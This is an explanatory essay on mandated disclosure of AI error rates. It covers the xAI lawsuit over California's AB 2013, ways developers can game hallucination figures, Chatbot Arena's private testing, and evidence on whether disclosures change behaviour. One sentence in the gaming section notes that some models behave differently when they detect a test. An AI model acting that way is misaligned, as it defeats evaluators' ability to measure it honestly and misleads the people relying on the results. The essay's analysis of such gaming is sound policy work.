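xAI, which now goes by the name SpaceXAI, has brought the case that could decide which test applies to AI. It is challenging California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The law lists 12 topics, including the sources of the data, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information. It has nothing on error rates. Even so, when xAI had only just sued, Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thought the suit worth following for its constitutional arguments, though the law itself was modest.

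Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that xAI wants the court to apply strict scrutiny. xAI also argues that the law is unconstitutionally vague and that revealing its trade secrets would amount to taking its property. California replies that the summaries are factual product information that helps people compare systems and judge where their limitations may come from. The state's attorney general calls this "classic commercial speech" in a brief quoted in MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

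On 4 March 2026, federal judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI hadn't shown it was likely to win. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that xAI's property claim didn't identify its supposed secrets precisely enough. The company appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. According to Popular AI, the court had not ruled by 28 November. The law remains in force, and the appeal concerns only whether to suspend it until the courts decide the main claims.

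Transformer's news article *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could also endanger SB 53, the RAISE Act and later disclosure laws. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer at one of the groups supporting California, expects the courts to favour the state but worries about the cost and uncertainty of repeated lawsuits. Each request for an injunction can leave a law's start date in doubt, even if the company eventually loses. If California won under intermediate scrutiny, companies would still have stronger grounds to sue than under the lighter test.

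A ruling by the same appeals court on 9 November 2026, about two California climate laws, suggests which disclosures it might let states require. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) reports that the court let the state require large companies to disclose their own greenhouse gas emissions and those from the energy they buy. But it found that the state probably violated the First Amendment by requiring companies to disclose indirect emissions, from sources such as suppliers and customers, and to report on the financial risks of climate change.

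The number of wrong answers a model gives on a fixed test looks more like a company's own emissions than like a forecast of financial risk, though the comparison shouldn't carry too much weight. The parts of Beyer's bill that ask for a model's "foreseen limitations or risks" seem more open to legal challenge, because they require the company to make predictions and judgements about its product.

An error-rate mandate would also avoid some of the objections to AB 2013. xAI complains that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals what to collect. A score on a public test reveals much less about how a company built its model. Outsiders such as Artificial Analysis already measure and publish such scores without access to the developers' secrets. A rule that named the test, the prompt and the search setting would be hard to call vague. Scores from private data, such as OpenAI's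 test on chats that users had flagged, might raise harder questions about confidentiality.

The developer's best argument would probably be that the required number isn't "purely factual and uncontroversial". Anthropic could point out how easily people would misread Fable 5.1's hallucination rate. It could also cite Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues' analysis of hidden value judgements, which is meant to improve accuracy rules but could also help a company challenge one. A law requiring only the four plain counts would be easier to defend, because readers could decide how to weight them. A compulsory "honesty score" would be much harder to defend, since researchers still disagree about what counts as a lie and a court might well find such a score controversial.

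## How can self-reported figures be gamed, and what limits it?

Developers required by law to publish an error rate usually still run the test themselves. If the figure affects sales or fines, a developer has a reason to improve it in the cheapest way, which may not be to make the model more honest. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people treat it as a target.

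### Better figures from the same model

A developer can game its figures even if every one it publishes is accurate. If it has run six factuality tests, it can publish only the two with the best results. It can let the model search the web during a quiz designed for models that can't. It can also test a version that customers don't get, perhaps one that uses more computing power on each answer or has instructions to be unusually cautious.

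A developer can also inflate a model's score by training it on the test questions. Suppose a model can answer half the questions in a public quiz of 1,000, and 200 of them are in its training data with their answers. If the model memorises all 200, it gains about 100 right answers and its score rises from 50% to 60%, though it has learned almost nothing that users ask about. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where public test questions circulate.

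A developer can eliminate errors by making a model abstain more often, as happened with Model C in the earlier 100-question example. It can also define "hallucination" more narrowly. Suppose reviewers find false statements in 300 of 10,000 medical summaries and judge that one of those 300 could seriously harm a patient. The developer could correctly report either a hallucination rate of 3% or a "severe hallucination rate" of 0.01%.

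Some models also behave differently when they detect a test, which can flatter the results of a developer that is trying to be fair.

The evidence from 2026 shows more clearly that developers could game their figures than that they did. They can still pick a test that suits them, as OpenAI may have done with its user-flagged chats, or modify a public one, as SpaceXAI did with MASK. Models did worse on reworded MMLU questions, which could mean they had memorised the originals, but ordinary sensitivity to wording could also explain the drop.

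### Twenty-seven private attempts

The most detailed evidence of gaming comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data on 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that the site let a few companies privately test many unreleased versions of a model and publish only the score they liked. In March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the site. Google had ten between January and March, and the start-up Reka had one.

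A developer that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best score tends to overstate the model's accuracy, even if all the versions are equally good, because each score is partly luck. Suppose ten versions would each answer half of all possible questions correctly, and each takes a different quiz of 1,000 questions. The scores will average 50%, with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The highest of ten such scores is, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect to report about 52.4%.

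Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where most of the researchers worked. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so luck can easily explain the gap. They then entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had done well in the company's own tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

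The site also did not guarantee that customers could use the version with the public score. Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, was an experimental version tuned for conversation, and people who downloaded the model got a different version.

In a further experiment, Singh and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed and varied the share that used Arena data. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks.

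Cohere competes on the Arena and had complained that the site showed its models too rarely, so it had an interest in the result. But the experiment with identical copies doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and a rival could repeat it. A bigger limitation is that the Arena measures which answer people prefer, and people may well prefer a fluent falsehood to "I don't know". Luck also affects scores less on a fixed factuality quiz, where every version gets the same questions. Publishing only the best of many results can still make error rates look better than they are, but these experiments don't show by how much.

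### A hallucination rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records and drafts clinical notes. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. Its advertising claimed that under 0.001% of outputs contained "critical" hallucinations and that fewer than one in 100,000 contained "severe" ones, which is the same rate. At least four major Texas hospitals used the product and sent the company patient data in real time.

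Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated the company under the state's deceptive trade practices law. His office alleged that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024) reports that the parties filed a settlement in court in late August 2024, with duties lasting through 2029. The law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, but Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes that the settlement included no penalties.

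Under the terms, Pieces has to:

- define any accuracy metric it uses in marketing and explain how it calculated the figure;
- avoid false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about accuracy and reliability;
- tell customers what kinds of data and models it used, what the product is for, and which limitations and misuses could cause errors or harm;
- answer the attorney general's written questions about compliance within 30 days.

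Lawyers disagree about whether the settlement also requires an outside auditor. Privacy World presents the auditor as a requirement, while Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* describes it as an alternative to explaining the metrics. If Kelley Drye is right, Pieces can comply by publishing its own definition and method, and nobody outside the company has to check the number.

Pieces denied any wrongdoing and maintained that its hallucination rate was accurate. In a statement to the HIPAA Journal, quoted in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it complained that Paxton's press release had misrepresented the agreement, which concerned how it reported hallucinations and did not mention safety. It added that the industry had no common scale for the severity of hallucinations in clinical summaries. That is a reasonable point, but it also means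 hospitals could learn little from the advertised rate. If each company defines "severe" for itself, hospitals can't compare products, and a company can lower its rate by moving errors into a milder category.

The settlement did not establish the true rate, but we can calculate how much evidence the advertised one would need. If a fraction p of all outputs contain a severe error, the chance of finding none in n randomly chosen outputs is (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 100,000, a company that finds no errors needs n to be large enough that this chance would be at most 5% if p were exactly 1 in 100,000:

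0.99999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99999) ≈ 299,600.

Reviewers would therefore have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. If they found one, they would need about 474,000 summaries to support the same claim, and if they found two, about 630,000. At ten minutes per summary, checking 300,000 would take 50,000 hours, or roughly 25 years of full-time work for one person. Pieces had produced 5.4 million summaries, more than enough for such a review. But a smaller review of 1,000 summaries that found no severe errors would only show that the rate was below about 3 in 1,000, which is 300 times the advertised limit.

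These calculations hold only if reviewers notice every severe error. If they notice only half, the company needs 600,000 clean summaries. An automated checker would be much cheaper, but somebody would first have to show that it rarely misses a severe error.

### A detector that was 98% accurate, or 53%

The Federal Trade Commission used a similar approach at the national level against Workado, which sold software meant to tell whether a person or an AI had written a text. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the company claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. The National Law Review quotes the commission's finding that independent testing put the accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%. The FTC proposed a settlement in April 2025.

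The complaint alleged that the underlying model's training suited it only to academic writing, although Workado had said the model was trained on a wide range of material, such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The 98% figure may have been more accurate for academic writing. If so, Workado advertised a result from favourable conditions as if it applied to all conditions. Under the FTC's final order, Workado can't make claims about how well its detectors work unless it has reliable evidence when it makes them. It must keep that evidence and email eligible customers about the settlement.

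A detector is easier to check than a chatbot or a medical summariser because anyone can test it on texts whose authors they know. Checking Pieces' claim requires confidential patient records and a clinician's time. Both cases concern figures the companies chose to advertise. A company that fears such a case can stop publishing its error rate unless a disclosure mandate requires it to continue.

### Surgeons, nursing homes and cars

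Other industries have had disclosure rules for much longer, with some discouraging results. In the early 1990s New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards on the outcomes of heart bypass surgery. A surgeon could improve the figures by operating better or by avoiding the sickest patients. Suppose a surgeon has 80 patients with a 1% risk of dying and 20 with a 10% risk. The expected death rate is 2.8%, but it falls to 1% if the surgeon turns the 20 away. Adjusting the figures for patients' risk helps, but surgeons can see signs of danger that the adjustment leaves out.

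Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, used national data on Medicare patients at risk for heart surgery. The data covered people who might have needed an operation as well as those who had one. This was important because turning away a sick patient improves the surgeon's record without improving the health of the whole group. They found that the report cards led providers to select patients. One benefit was that a larger share of the sicker patients went to teaching hospitals, which NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients* says may be better equipped for complex cases. But overall, the report cards increased the use of medical resources and worsened health, particularly for sicker patients. Dranove and colleagues concluded that patients and society were worse off, at least in the short run.

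The closest AI equivalent of a surgeon who avoids high-risk patients is a model that declines hard questions. But a patient whom every surgeon avoids may die, while a person whose chatbot says "I don't know" can look elsewhere and may be better off than with a guess. Refusals are also easier to detect in AI because a test can put the same questions to every model and count how many each one declines, whereas a surgeon's death rate leaves out the patients the surgeon never operated on.

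Medicare's star ratings for US nursing homes are more like an AI developer's model card. Inspectors visit, but the homes report much of the information, including many of the facts about their residents' health. They also reported their own staffing levels until 2018, when Medicare switched to payroll records for its ratings. A home that wants to exaggerate its staffing now has to falsify records it also uses to pay people. That remedy would be hard to copy for chatbots, because a developer's servers may store every conversation but don't automatically record which answers were false.

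Carmakers in the EU gamed a more objective measure, official carbon emission ratings, which come from laboratory tests. Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the ratings with how cars performed on the road. A Cato Institute brief on the research, with the same title, reports that the average gap had grown to more than 50% for model year 2014 cars. About 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel economy since the policy began was false. At $40 per ton of carbon, the missing reductions would have been worth $1.2 billion a year between 2010 and 2014 if the pattern held across Europe.

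Reynaert and Sallee's simulations suggest that car buyers gained on balance, even those fooled by the ratings. Gaming the test cost carmakers less than improving the cars, and part of the saving reached buyers as lower prices. The extra carbon harmed everyone else. A gamed hallucination rate could have a similar effect if it made chatbots cheaper for employers while errors harmed people like the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely accused of murder.

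The comparison with cars is limited, though, because fuel consumption is a single physical quantity that drivers can measure whenever they fill the tank. Chatbot users often don't notice a false answer, so a gap between tested and everyday accuracy could grow for years without anyone having the data to detect it.

### Which remedies catch which methods?

No single remedy deals with every kind of gaming. The table assumes that whoever applies the remedy does it competently.

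| Method of gaming | Secret questions | Outside tester | Sample of real conversations | Audit of the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a favourable test | No | Yes, if the tester chooses the test | Yes | Partly, by revealing unpublished results |
| Testing a different version | No | Yes, if the tester uses an ordinary customer account | Yes | Yes |
| Training on the questions | Yes, until they leak | Only with new or secret questions | Yes | Partly, by searching the training data |
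| Raising abstention | No | Yes, if the tester counts abstentions | Yes, if reviewers count them | Yes, if the auditor sees the counts |
| Redefining "hallucination" | No | Yes | Only with a fixed definition | Yes, if the auditor checks the definition |

Secret questions are expensive because testing a model that runs on the developer's computers reveals the questions to the developer. Singh and colleagues point out that a company whose model runs through its own service can collect every question the Arena sends it. When Cohere entered three versions of a model instead of one, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. A contract could forbid developers to keep the questions, but outsiders would struggle to check whether they complied.

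Even without the exact questions, a developer can train a model on a test's typical subjects and format. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper about organisations that hide some or all of their testing process, describes this risk in Chatbot Arena. Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the answer key, and even expert-written tests have them. A tester could publish each set of questions after retiring it, but would then have to keep paying for new ones.

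Chatbot Arena was an outside tester, so independence alone isn't enough to prevent gaming. The site allowed private tests and had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to users, though it officially listed only 47 as retired. Singh and colleagues want it to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit on private tests, such as three versions at a time. Similar rules would suit a factuality test. A tester that depends on developers for business will also be reluctant to offend them. A regulator could choose the tester and charge developers for the work, though this would probably slow testing.

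Error rates measured on real conversations are the hardest to game. A developer can't train on questions that users haven't asked yet, and the sample comes from the product people use. Suppose reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and find a false claim in 30. The estimated error rate is 3%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. At half an hour per conversation, the review would take 500 hours of work, which any leading developer could pay for.

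That sample would be far too small to measure rare but serious errors. If one conversation in 500 is about a private individual, the reviewers will see about two such conversations. They would need to add more of them, which someone would have to find by searching private chats. Users may object to strangers reading their medical or legal questions, and removing names for privacy would make it impossible to check claims about named people. The error rate can also fall because people start asking easier questions, so a regulator would still want a fixed quiz alongside the sample.

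Penalties for false figures are easy to write into law, but they deter developers only if somebody can show that a figure is false. They also don't cover most of the methods above, which produce figures that are accurate but misleading. The size of the penalty also matters. Pieces had announced a $25 million funding round about a week before the Texas settlement became public, so a single $10,000 penalty would have meant little to it, though many violations could have added up. Heavy penalties may lead nervous lawyers to replace a useful number with a vague statement that the model can make mistakes, so a mandate would have to specify which number to publish as well as punish false ones.

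### Auditors by 31 December

An auditor can see things that an outside tester can't. To check an error rate, the auditor would confirm that the developer tested the version it sells, read the log of every test run, including unpublished ones, and regrade a sample of answers by hand. This takes people who understand both AI and auditing, and there aren't many of them. It also requires access to trade secrets. The developer usually chooses and pays the auditor, as it does outside testers, and the auditor checks only what the contract covers.

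Six leading companies have now promised to hire one. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page set of voluntary commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. The accord had no deadlines until December, when Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported these:

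| Date | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The commitments remain voluntary and create no new legal requirements, though President Trump called the accord morally binding. A company that misses a deadline might face embarrassment. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

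The accord's controls concern models' capabilities and alignment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and models that hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways, but it does not name factual accuracy as a risk. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* also focuses on access to "digital or technical systems". An auditor might treat a model that deceives its users as an alignment problem, and would then examine some forms of dishonesty. But the auditor could complete all the work the accord describes without checking any hallucination rates. The companies could add a check of their published error rates to the auditors' contracts at fairly little extra cost, since the auditors will probably need access to the models anyway.

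## Does publishing error rates change behaviour?

An accurate, audited error rate only helps if somebody acts on it. An employer might choose another chatbot or check an answer before believing it, and a developer might retrain its model to avoid bad headlines. Governments have relied on similar responses to nutrition labels, mortgage forms and hygiene grades for decades, so there is plenty of evidence on how often people and companies respond.

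### A poor record

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) studied 18 major disclosure policies and found that they fail more often than they succeed. The book still favours well-designed disclosure. People need to get the information when they make a decision, in a form they can use, and companies need to notice that customers are choosing differently. Star ratings for how easily new cars roll over do this well, because they turn complicated probabilities into something a buyer can compare in a showroom.

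*Transparency Policies* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2007), a policy brief from the same project, lists conditions that a problem should meet before a government tries to solve it through disclosure. AI errors meet some of them, since developers can reduce errors and customers can switch products. They fit less well with another condition, that people agree on how to measure improvement. The last condition is that society can accept protecting some people and not others. The US Congress could have required petrol pumps to display lead levels and let drivers choose, but it banned leaded petrol because it wouldn't accept leaving some children more exposed. The Norwegian whom ChatGPT accused of murder is in a similar position, because his protection would depend on whether an employer had read about the chatbot's faults.

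Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, think governments should give up on disclosure mandates. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), a summary of their book of the same name, Ben-Shahar blames the mandates' failure on two problems. One is overload, when a single disclosure is too long or difficult to use. The other is accumulation, when people receive too many disclosures to pay attention to them all. For example, after the 2008 financial crisis, a US agency designed a better mortgage form that did well in laboratory tests, but home buyers receive it in a stack of at least 50 forms. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that companies prefer disclosure to other kinds of regulation, which helps explain why these laws pass so easily.

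A single 319-page system card is enough to overload a reader. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also doubt that simplifying disclosures helps, because one number can't capture a complex choice. The confusion over hallucination rates supports their doubt.

*TMI?*, Bubb's 2015 review of the book, accepts that people seldom study disclosures but rejects a general presumption against them. Bubb argues that some disclosures work through quick impressions, without careful reading, and that a single score may be useful in some settings. He wants researchers to test which disclosures work. The most famous test was of letter grades posted in restaurant windows.

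### Los Angeles grades its restaurants

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to issue hygiene grades for restaurants to display in their windows, starting in January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, a study published in 2003, combined inspection records with hospital admissions and the sales-tax data of 13,544 restaurants. They reported three effects:

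- Inspection scores rose by about 5%.
- An A grade brought in 5% more revenue than a B, whereas revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the grades appeared.
- Hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

The third result, a drop in illness, was the most important because it suggested that kitchens really had become cleaner. Inspection scores could have risen just because inspectors became more generous once a bad grade could ruin a business. Nearly 30 places, from New York City to South Korea, later adopted restaurant grades.

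Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, came to doubt the illness finding while designing a trial of grades in the Seattle area. Hospital admissions there fluctuated so much that even a 20% fall would have been hard to detect. They then extended the Los Angeles hospital data from five years to 26. One of California's largest salmonella outbreaks had hit the south of the state around 1994, and admissions in Los Angeles were already falling when grading began.

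The original study compared Los Angeles with the rest of California. Suppose admissions fell from 100 to 70 in Los Angeles and from 100 to 90 elsewhere in the state. Under that comparison, 20 of the 30 fewer admissions in Los Angeles would be attributed to the grades. But if admissions also fell from 100 to 70 in nearby counties that had no new grades, the grades probably explain none of the drop. Ho and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they applied the original method to southern counties that hadn't changed their grading and got almost the same apparent effect. They also found that the statistical model had left out a term needed to let different illnesses follow different trends outside Los Angeles. In one version, adding the term cut the estimated effect by about two-thirds, and chance could explain the rest.

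In a reply also titled *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Jin and Leslie (2019) defend their conclusion by comparing Los Angeles with all the rest of California. They concede that the fall is not statistically significant when Los Angeles is compared only with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the grades may have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. That is possible, but the outbreak seems a better explanation because it also accounts for the decline before 1998.

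Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the other two findings, so customers may well have responded to the grades. Without the finding that illness fell, though, we can't tell how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from more lenient inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, notes that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego. Published AI error rates have the same weakness, so if they fall after a mandate, we would want to see errors fall in real conversations too.

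There is better evidence about where to post a grade. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. The researchers then added an alert only for restaurants with serious violations, and purchase intentions fell by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received an alert were also less likely to get another. People saw these notices while deciding where to eat, but they rarely see error rates in a PDF on a developer's website while deciding which AI model to use.

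### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Chatbot users already see one disclosure, the line near the text box saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on whether such notices work. They distinguish between suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and relying on it. A warning can make people more suspicious without making them check the answer.

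General warnings had the weakest and most mixed results in the review. In a randomised trial with medical students, the standard ChatGPT warning did not significantly change how often they took its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, a stronger message about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI, but the false claims they then read still influenced them.

A third experiment gave 400 people AI advice on logic questions from a law school admission test and on estimating quantities in pictures. A permanent disclaimer and two other measures reduced blind reliance in at least some cases. However, people generally got no better at telling good advice from bad, and some became more confident after relying on wrong advice. Getting people to ignore a chatbot more often is fairly easy, but they then miss some correct answers too.

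Some of the evidence is positive. *Campus AI vs Commercial AI* (2025), a study of chatbots that universities offer under their own name, cites research in which warnings helped users detect more hallucinations. It also notes that organisations can remove the warning when they put their brand on someone else's model. New York's vetoed bill would have made the warning compulsory, but on this evidence the effect on users would probably have been small.

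Specific warnings look more promising. In one study in the review, people who read descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail became better at catching its errors in three different kinds of task. An employer who reads "This chatbot often invents details about private individuals" knows which answers to check, whereas "This chatbot can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer.

### Stating the accuracy

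The classic experiment on publishing accuracy figures, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019), predates ChatGPT. It asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. After each guess, they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some had read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, while others had seen no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions, so only the stated accuracy could make the groups differ.

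People who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often, but those who read 60% or 70% did not follow it significantly less than those given no figure. If chatbot users react the same way, publishing a good score will make them more trusting, but publishing a bad one will make them hardly more careful than publishing no score.

The stated accuracy also had less influence once participants learned how well the model had performed. At first, it explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer. Halfway through, they learned that the model had been right 80% of the time so far, and stated accuracy then explained about 1.4%. In a second experiment, participants learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time. After that, it made no detectable difference whether they had originally read 60% or 90%.

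Chatbot users never get such a progress report. Someone who asks about tax rules may not learn for months, if ever, that an answer was wrong, so a published score could influence them for much longer than it did people in the experiment. That would help if the score reflected the person's own questions, but we have seen that it usually doesn't.

Explaining the number better may not solve this. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could make a stated accuracy easier to understand, but that better understanding didn't necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately. This isn't very surprising, because an average doesn't show which answers are wrong. If a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a user has time to check 20, checking at random will catch two errors on average.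 With a signal beside each answer that picked out 20 doubtful ones, including six of the errors, the user would catch six by checking those 20.

### A signal beside each answer

Signals of this kind exist, but people don't respond to them much. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Meta, showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer. The answer was about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and was either correct or incorrect. The incorrect medical answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct one. Some screenshots had no indicator, and others had a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or sources with a sentence expressing confidence or doubt.

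Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Answers marked as high confidence averaged 3.77 and those marked as low confidence 3.62, so a low-confidence marking barely lowered their ratings. Correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63, so participants could barely tell them apart. The marking's effect on trust disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. A confidence marking is meant to help before anyone knows the truth, so this last result is a weaker objection to it than it may seem.

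The experiment measured people's opinions of a screenshot and didn't give them a chance to check the answer. The confidence markings were also unrelated to whether the answer was correct, so the results can't show how much a reliable signal would help someone who used it for weeks. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022), an earlier experiment, found that a model's average accuracy, both stated and observed, generally had a larger effect on whether people followed it than its confidence in a single prediction.

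One difficulty is that people disagree about what "85% confident" means. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users. Some took this to mean the chance that the answer was right, and others the share of the answer that was right or how closely it matched its source. One thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

In a survey of 1,000 users, about 95% said they checked some but not all answers, usually by searching online or looking at the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot how confident it was was one of the least common methods. People may overstate how careful they are. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy.

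Showing sources has worked better than showing confidence labels. In one experiment in Blanchard and colleagues' review, citing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because an explanation makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), web search results next to an answer helped people spot hallucinations, but people also rated the system lower because they could see its mistakes. Lower ratings give developers a commercial reason to leave out one of the more useful kinds of disclosure, which is an argument for requiring it.

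*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot gave a wrong answer, people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to reach the right one. Together with the speed-dating experiment, this gives some support to Li and colleagues' accuracy paradox, the idea that good scores make the remaining errors more dangerous. No experiment here tested whether publishing a factuality score increases trust and whether that trust then leads to more harm.

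### A bad score makes the news

Developers might change their models in response to published error rates even if users ignore the figures. The best-known case began in April 2025, when OpenAI published a system card for two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Both had much higher hallucination rates than the older o1 on PersonQA, OpenAI's test of facts about people.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither (calculated) |
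|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

OpenAI said that o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct and more incorrect ones, but that the cause needed more research. If both percentages are shares of all the questions, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than o1, and abstained much less often. The extra right answers could reflect greater knowledge or just more correct guesses.

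TechCrunch reported the higher rates within days, and in May The New York Times published an article about hallucinations getting worse as AI became more powerful. Very few readers of either would have opened the system card.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and reported that the reasoning version's rate of false claims was 65% lower than o3's. That figure doesn't show that the bad publicity had worked, because it came from a different test, which used prompts typical of ChatGPT and let the model search the web. In the same month OpenAI released two downloadable models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, with PersonQA hallucination rates of 49% and 53%. Fairly small models can be expected to have high rates, but even after the earlier headlines, OpenAI evidently didn't treat a bad score on this test as a reason to hold a model back. The gpt-oss card also gave o4-mini's rate as 36%, down from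 48% in April. A 12-point change for a model with the same name makes even the PersonQA figures hard to compare over time. OpenAI then switched to other tests again in its cards for GPT-5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

As in the restaurant dispute, it helps to compare OpenAI with its competitors. The o3 story was not about Google's models, but Gemini's score on SimpleQA Verified also improved a lot in one generation. That points to causes the whole industry shared, such as better training methods and customers who complain about errors. A spillover is also possible, as in the counties around Los Angeles, because Google's managers could have read the o3 story too.

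Internal records could settle whether publication made a difference, if they showed that a published figure had changed a training decision. So could a comparison between faults that OpenAI measured and published and similar faults that it measured and kept private. If OpenAI reduced the published faults faster, publicity would be a likely reason. Until someone produces such evidence, the episode shows that journalists can bring a bad figure in a system card to a large audience, but not that the coverage made OpenAI's models more accurate. A developer could also respond to bad coverage by quietly dropping the test.

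### Do buyers use the scores?

There is little direct evidence that publishing error rates changes behaviour. Yin and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose between pairs of hypothetical models for predicting whether criminals would reoffend. The three properties that most influenced their choices were stated accuracy, the amount of training data and who had made the model. But the participants weren't spending money. Texas hospitals bought software from Pieces Technologies while the company was advertising a tiny hallucination rate, but we don't know whether any of them chose it for that reason.

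Governments could have more influence because they buy on a large scale. A July 2025 executive order required US federal agencies to buy only language models that answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The order doesn't specify a test or a maximum error rate, so an agency could comply without comparing factuality scores.

Ranking sites do use the scores. Factuality counts towards Artificial Analysis' main ranking, so a model whose accuracy on the test rises by 20 points gains two points overall and may move up the list. This gives developers an incentive to improve their scores even if buyers have never heard of the test.

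Ben-Shahar would object that such intermediaries do their work without any disclosure mandate. They can quiz models themselves, but only the developer can measure error rates in everyday conversations.

### The right readers and the right form

A published error rate can work even if few users read it. If a hospital's purchasing department chooses a chatbot for 2,000 nurses, one person there who understands the figures can protect all the nurses. Ranking sites, journalists, regulators and rival developers can have a similar effect. These readers need the four plain counts, the test conditions and results by subject. They can read a long document, but a standard layout would save them a lot of work.

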